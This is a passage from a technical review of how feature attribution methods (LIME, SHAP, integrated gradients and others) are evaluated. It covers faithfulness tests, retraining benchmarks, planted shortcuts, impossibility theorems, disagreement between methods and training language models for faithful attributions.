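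The choice of alterations can therefore favour one method, as Pereira and colleagues found when they compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on tabular data. One of their faithfulness measures alters features and compares the attributions with the resulting changes in the prediction. For samples that all their models classified correctly, average scores across groups of models with different accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation, from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP, and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. They suggest that ablation scored highly because it alters features in much the same way as the measure does. When they instead removed features cumulatively in order of importance, as in a deletion curve, the three methods scored almost the same.

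LIME's explanations were generally the most stable when the input changed slightly. In one group of accurate models, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for KernelSHAP. But stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful. LIME had the lowest faithfulness scores, and a method that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable. KernelSHAP's instability may come partly from sampling, because each explanation used 200 samples and one dataset had 1,776 features. Repeating the explanation on unchanged inputs would show how much of the variation was due to sampling.

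### Retraining after removal

Deleting pixels produces unrealistic photographs, so the output may drop for that reason alone and not because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two effects with ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, between 10% and 90%, with the average colour.
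3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after replacing the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

The new network was trained on altered images, so such images now resemble its training data. If removing the highest-ranked pixels lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, the highest-ranked pixels probably contained more of the useful information. On ImageNet, a network retrained with 90% of the pixels replaced at random still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% on intact images. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random selection. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did better.

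The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the attribution explained. Suppose a table has two identical columns and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that column. But if the analyst removes it and retrains, the new model can use the second column and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct attribution a bad score. ROAR therefore measures how much information the selected features contain that the others lack, which is useful for choosing features but is a poor test of faithfulness to one model. It also requires a full training run for each attribution method at each share of features removed.

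### Removing text from a prompt

Language models raise the same problem, since a prompt with most of its words missing is hardly normal text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model unchanged and compare the attribution with random choices. They keep the top 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and compute

retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (full score − score with empty text)

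They then repeat this for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats.

In one worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and empty text a score of 0.50. Deleting every token except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72. Retention, the share of the original score's margin over empty text that remains, is therefore 0.22/0.28 = 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. If the other tokens are replaced with tokens from unrelated examples instead of deleted, the score is 0.61, retention falls to 0.39, and the win rate falls to 68%.

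Basu and Chakraborty tested raw attention and gradients on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. They counted a win rate above 55% as evidence of faithfulness. For attention, switching from deletion to replacement changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 cases. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. But on long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, so neither way of removing text is consistently stricter.

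With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had a win rate below 50%, and most of those 18 used gradients. A few were close enough to 50% that they could be due to chance, but others were far below it. The win rate also depended on the wording of the instruction. On short film reviews, attention's win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts.

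Comparing against random deletions matters because deleting almost any text changes a model's output. In a separate test on written reasoning steps, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.86 out of 1 on an ordinary removal measure for one sentiment task, but the win rate against random steps was only 20%.

Another source of error is the amount of text each method keeps. An existing measure of sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then checks how close the model's predictions stay to the originals. Huang and Chan found that on film reviews this kept an average of 80 words for random scores, 18 for integrated gradients and 8 for another method. Random scores contain no information about the model, yet their sufficiency was 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients.

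Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words on average. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.64 and 0.16. The first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second 0.8. Squaring the first method's scores makes them identical to the second's, so both methods get the same result on the corrected measure.

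With this correction, every attribution method had better average sufficiency than random scores on both models, but no method was clearly best. The highest averages on the two models were 0.505 and 0.467, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. The methods generally beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. When Huang and Chan removed the high-scoring words instead, random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test still sets the embeddings of removed words to zero, so the altered prompts remain artificial.

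### Planted ground truth

A researcher can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a case in which she knows what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text classifiers in which the researcher inserts an artificial shortcut into the training data, verifies that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether the attribution ranks it near the top. The verification is essential because a low rank for the shortcut is correct if the model doesn't use it.

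For language models, the researcher can put the shortcut in the instructions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. In 86 cases, the instructions told the model to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained arbitrary code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules required one word, some accepted any of several, and others required two together. Without the rule, the probability of "emergency" was below 2%, so medical knowledge couldn't explain a positive answer.

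When either of two words was enough to trigger a planted rule, KernelSHAP recovered the interaction between them in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases when it explained probabilities, and in 89.3% to 100% when it explained log-odds. It did worse on probabilities because they saturate. For example, a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

Delaunay also generated 300 emergency-room notes with known medical warning signs. A third of them included an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family. The test measures how many of the top-ranked words come from the warning signs and how many from the irrelevant sentence. It gives weaker evidence than a test with a planted rule, since the model may have reached the right answer from other words.

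Human annotations aren't ground truth either. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between a win rate and overlap with the words people had highlighted as evidence. Even a properly planted shortcut is a limited test, because a method that finds one conspicuous code word may still fail when a model combines many weak clues.

### A minimum report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. For a single explanation, the essentials fit into six entries:

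| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Output | The model, and whether the numbers explain a logit, a probability or something else |
| Features | Pixels, patches, words or columns; any grouping; whether the display drops signs or clips values |
| Baseline | The reference input or background set, and how absent features get their values |
| Samples | The method and its path or kernel; the number of steps, masks or draws; the seeds and the variation between runs |
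| Fit | The error in the sum, or the surrogate's R-squared on new samples |
| Checks | At least one randomisation test, one faithfulness measure and one stability measure, with their settings, and any known weakness that applies |

The example for an image classifier shows that such a report can be short. It attributes the logit of the predicted class to individual pixels, using a heavily blurred image as the baseline and 200 steps along a straight line. The integration error is below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The method passed weight randomisation and had an insertion area of 0.74. To interpret those two results, a reader would also need to know whether the randomisation test compared signed or absolute maps, and what insertion area a random order of pixels would have given.

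## Why attributions that pass the tests can still mislead

An attribution can satisfy completeness, change when someone randomises the network's weights, and still fail to answer the user's question. For example, an applicant refused a loan may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at questions of this kind.

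### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

A feature can receive the same attribution in two models even though raising it slightly increases one model's output and decreases the other's. Let each model have a single feature x, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. But at the input, the slope is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second.

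Two models can also behave identically near the input and get different attributions. If the first model's output at the baseline were 5 instead of 0, but its outputs between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 stayed the same, the attribution would be −4.

With several features, the proof also needs linearity, which here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. When a model depends on only one of its features, a complete and linear method must therefore give that feature the whole change in output, as in the examples above.

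The theorem has two conditions:

- **The input and baseline.** The feature can vary continuously around the input, and at least part of the baseline or background set lies outside the range the user is asking about.
- **The possible models.** For each behaviour the user wants to tell apart, the class of models includes those that behave that way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

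Suppose the user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls with the feature. By the theorem, her lowest success rate on any rising model and her lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin reaches this limit, with a success rate of 0.5 for both kinds of model.

The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, and it doesn't apply when the possible models are very simple, such as weighted sums. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. In one respect the theorem is stronger than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, because the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

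A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over families of functions. One family consists of the functions ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at the input x = 1, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these functions. This share depends heavily on the baseline. It is about 30% for a background set whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, but only about 2% for a single baseline of 0.8.

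They then tested real networks, ten trained on each of eight datasets (five of tables and three of small images). For each network they took 20 test inputs, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, which few users would ask about.

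### Querying the model directly

A user who can state her question precisely can often answer it by changing the input and rerunning the model. Bilodeau and colleagues needed 20 queries per feature to find the true answers in their experiments, or 200 for a table with ten columns. Their KernelSHAP explanations of the same tables used 500 masks, each filled in from 100 background rows, which comes to about 50,000 queries.

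Guaranteeing the answer takes an extra assumption, because a model could change sharply between the values the user tries. Suppose its slope never exceeds L. The user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε, and she tries n random values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives the chance of detecting such an effect as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

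With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.6^n, or 92% after five queries. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For a watermark covering ten pixels, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Users of real networks also rarely know L.

### Suppressor variables

An attribution that correctly describes the model can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world, such as a researcher looking for the brain region where seizures start. In the earlier example from Gjølbye and colleagues, one sensor, x1, records a signal plus noise, and a second, x2, records only the noise. The best model, x1 − x2, therefore relies on x2 even though x2 contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable.

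Suppose one sensor reads x1, a signal plus independent noise, a second reads x2, the noise alone, and the model recovers the signal by computing x1 − x2. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 9, x1 on its own explains 10% of the variation in the signal and x2 explains none, but together they explain all of it. The gradient of the model is (1, −1), and an unpenalised linear surrogate fitted to noisy copies of the input gives the same weights. More samples or a different level of added noise wouldn't help, because both methods already recover how the model uses its inputs correctly. Neither measures how the two sensors vary together in real data.

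In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight in a linear model with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the example, x1 has variance 10, x2 has variance 9, and their covariance is 9. The corrected values are 10 − 9 = 1 for x1 and 9 − 9 = 0 for x2.

PatternLocal, which Gjølbye and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends this correction to non-linear models by regressing each feature on a local surrogate's output for nearby training examples. In one of their examples, the best model is based on (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), where x3 contains only noise. The gradient of this product at (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) is (1, 2, 1), which PatternLocal corrects to (1, 2, 0).

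That calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, and a narrow neighbourhood weakens the correction. In the two-sensor example with Gaussian data, a Gaussian kernel of width 10 gives x2 a value of −0.08 for every 1 given to x1. With a width of 1, x2 gets −0.90, so the correction changes almost nothing.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which small geometric shapes determine the class and the background is noise. It clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and neighbouring noise pixels were correlated, it did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes did worse.

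They also inserted artificial lesions into brain scans. The table shows how far the attributions would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and how much importance fell outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
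| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 80% |

PatternLocal improved on LIME in every column, but it had the shortest distance only when the comparison was limited to the highest scores. Even then, most of the importance fell outside the lesions, partly because the patches didn't follow the lesions' outlines. The comparison also somewhat favors PatternLocal, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned its kernel width and other settings against the known answers, which users don't have for real data. Several competing methods had no settings to tune.

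The original weights are still the right ones for predicting what happens if the second sensor breaks. If the signal is 1, the noise is 3 and the broken sensor reads 0, the model's output rises from 1 to 4, as expected from that sensor's weight of −1.

### How much methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The paper tested them on two tabular datasets (criminal defendants and loan applicants), news text and photographs. It measured how many of the top features two explanations share, whether those features have the same rank and sign, and how well the full rankings match.

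For a network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed. The first group returns slopes and the second returns contributions measured from a baseline, so much of the disagreement isn't an error by either group.

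Agreement varied widely on text and photographs:

| Data | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| News text | Same word at the same rank in the top 11, most pairs of methods | Below 0.1 |
| News text | Shared words in the top 11, plain gradient and gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Photographs, patches | Rank correlation of LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixels | Rank correlation of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

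Such figures need a comparison with chance. The defendants' data has only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations and said which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input only 7.0%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, and whether the explanation matched their intuition.

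Only 14 survey participants said they had encountered disagreements in their daily work. Of these, 86% used arbitrary rules to settle them or didn't know how. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

A newer comparison shows that the best method also depends on the measure. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises a study of three networks that detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, matched pathologists' annotations best, with an average overlap of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. SHAP had the highest faithfulness score, 0.61. More accurate networks also produced explanations closer to the pathologists' annotations, with a correlation of 0.81, so the overlap partly measures the network rather than the explanation method.

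### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if an error in one would probably have made them disagree. Many attribution methods share assumptions, so a wrong assumption can cause the same error in all of them. In the running example at (2, 0.5), plain gradients, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation all give (0, 0), although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Gradients and linear surrogates also share the suppressor problem.

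Developers can also make explanations agree on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanations as something developers can control during training. Explanations that agree because of such training don't independently confirm each other. People can also manipulate attributions to misrepresent a model while barely changing its predictions.

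Agreement between two checks is more informative when they use different kinds of evidence. If a gradient map highlights a hospital tag on an X-ray, covering the tag and rerunning the network is a better check than making a second gradient map.

### Do attributions help people find faults?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attributions reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They then added the cue to images that a model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the cue's class, and as normal if it moved no more than 10%.

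One study compared maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. When the analyst knew which cue to look for, the maps could reveal reliance on a tag or stripes, but they worked less well for blur. The maps also wrongly suggested that normal models relied on the cue.

An analyst who doesn't know the cue the faulty model relies on may inspect only images without it. On such images, the faulty model's maps didn't differ enough from the normal model's to identify it conclusively. This is partly a limit of any local explanation, since a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag.

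Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. No explanation helped participants who didn't know about the possible cues. Among those who did, only explanations based on named concepts helped, and only when the cues were visible. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method in the study, so the result may not hold for other attribution methods.

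*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with those of models that don't. In practice, an analyst often has only one model and can't make this comparison.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists' outlines of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven methods did worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did worst relative to that benchmark when the diseased area was small or had a complex shape. A poor match could mean that the map was wrong, or that the network had used evidence elsewhere in the image. Either would be a reason not to use the map to locate disease.

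### Training models for faithful attribution

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues propose training models so that attributions match the effects of interventions. They set two main conditions for faithfulness. An attribution must predict what happens after an intervention, and the intervention must produce a state that occurred in the model's training. They argue that ordinary gradients can fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and that word-removal methods can fail the second.

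The company Guide Labs trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, by replacing random tokens with a mask symbol and having the model recover them, so the model learns that the mask stands for a missing token. The attribution of an input token is the drop in the output's logit when the mask replaces that token.

A second part of the design splits the logit into contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. For example, a logit of 5 could consist of 3 from "sports", 1 from "finance" and 1 from the remainder. Removing the sports contribution then lowers the logit by exactly 3. The label "sports" may still be incomplete, because the variable could also carry information about gender.

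Madsen and colleagues built a system that labeled over a trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts. The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters. In their experiments, adding it imposed a small, fixed penalty across a thousandfold range of training compute. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. All of this evidence comes from the developer.

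The full method has to begin in pretraining, so it can't be added to an existing model. Fine-tuning a model on masked inputs takes less compute, but Madsen and colleagues expect it to give weaker guarantees.

Training on masked text makes removal a fairer test, but it doesn't solve the problem of repeated facts. Masking one copy of a fact at a time would still give each copy a score near zero, as leave-one-out did in the bridge example.
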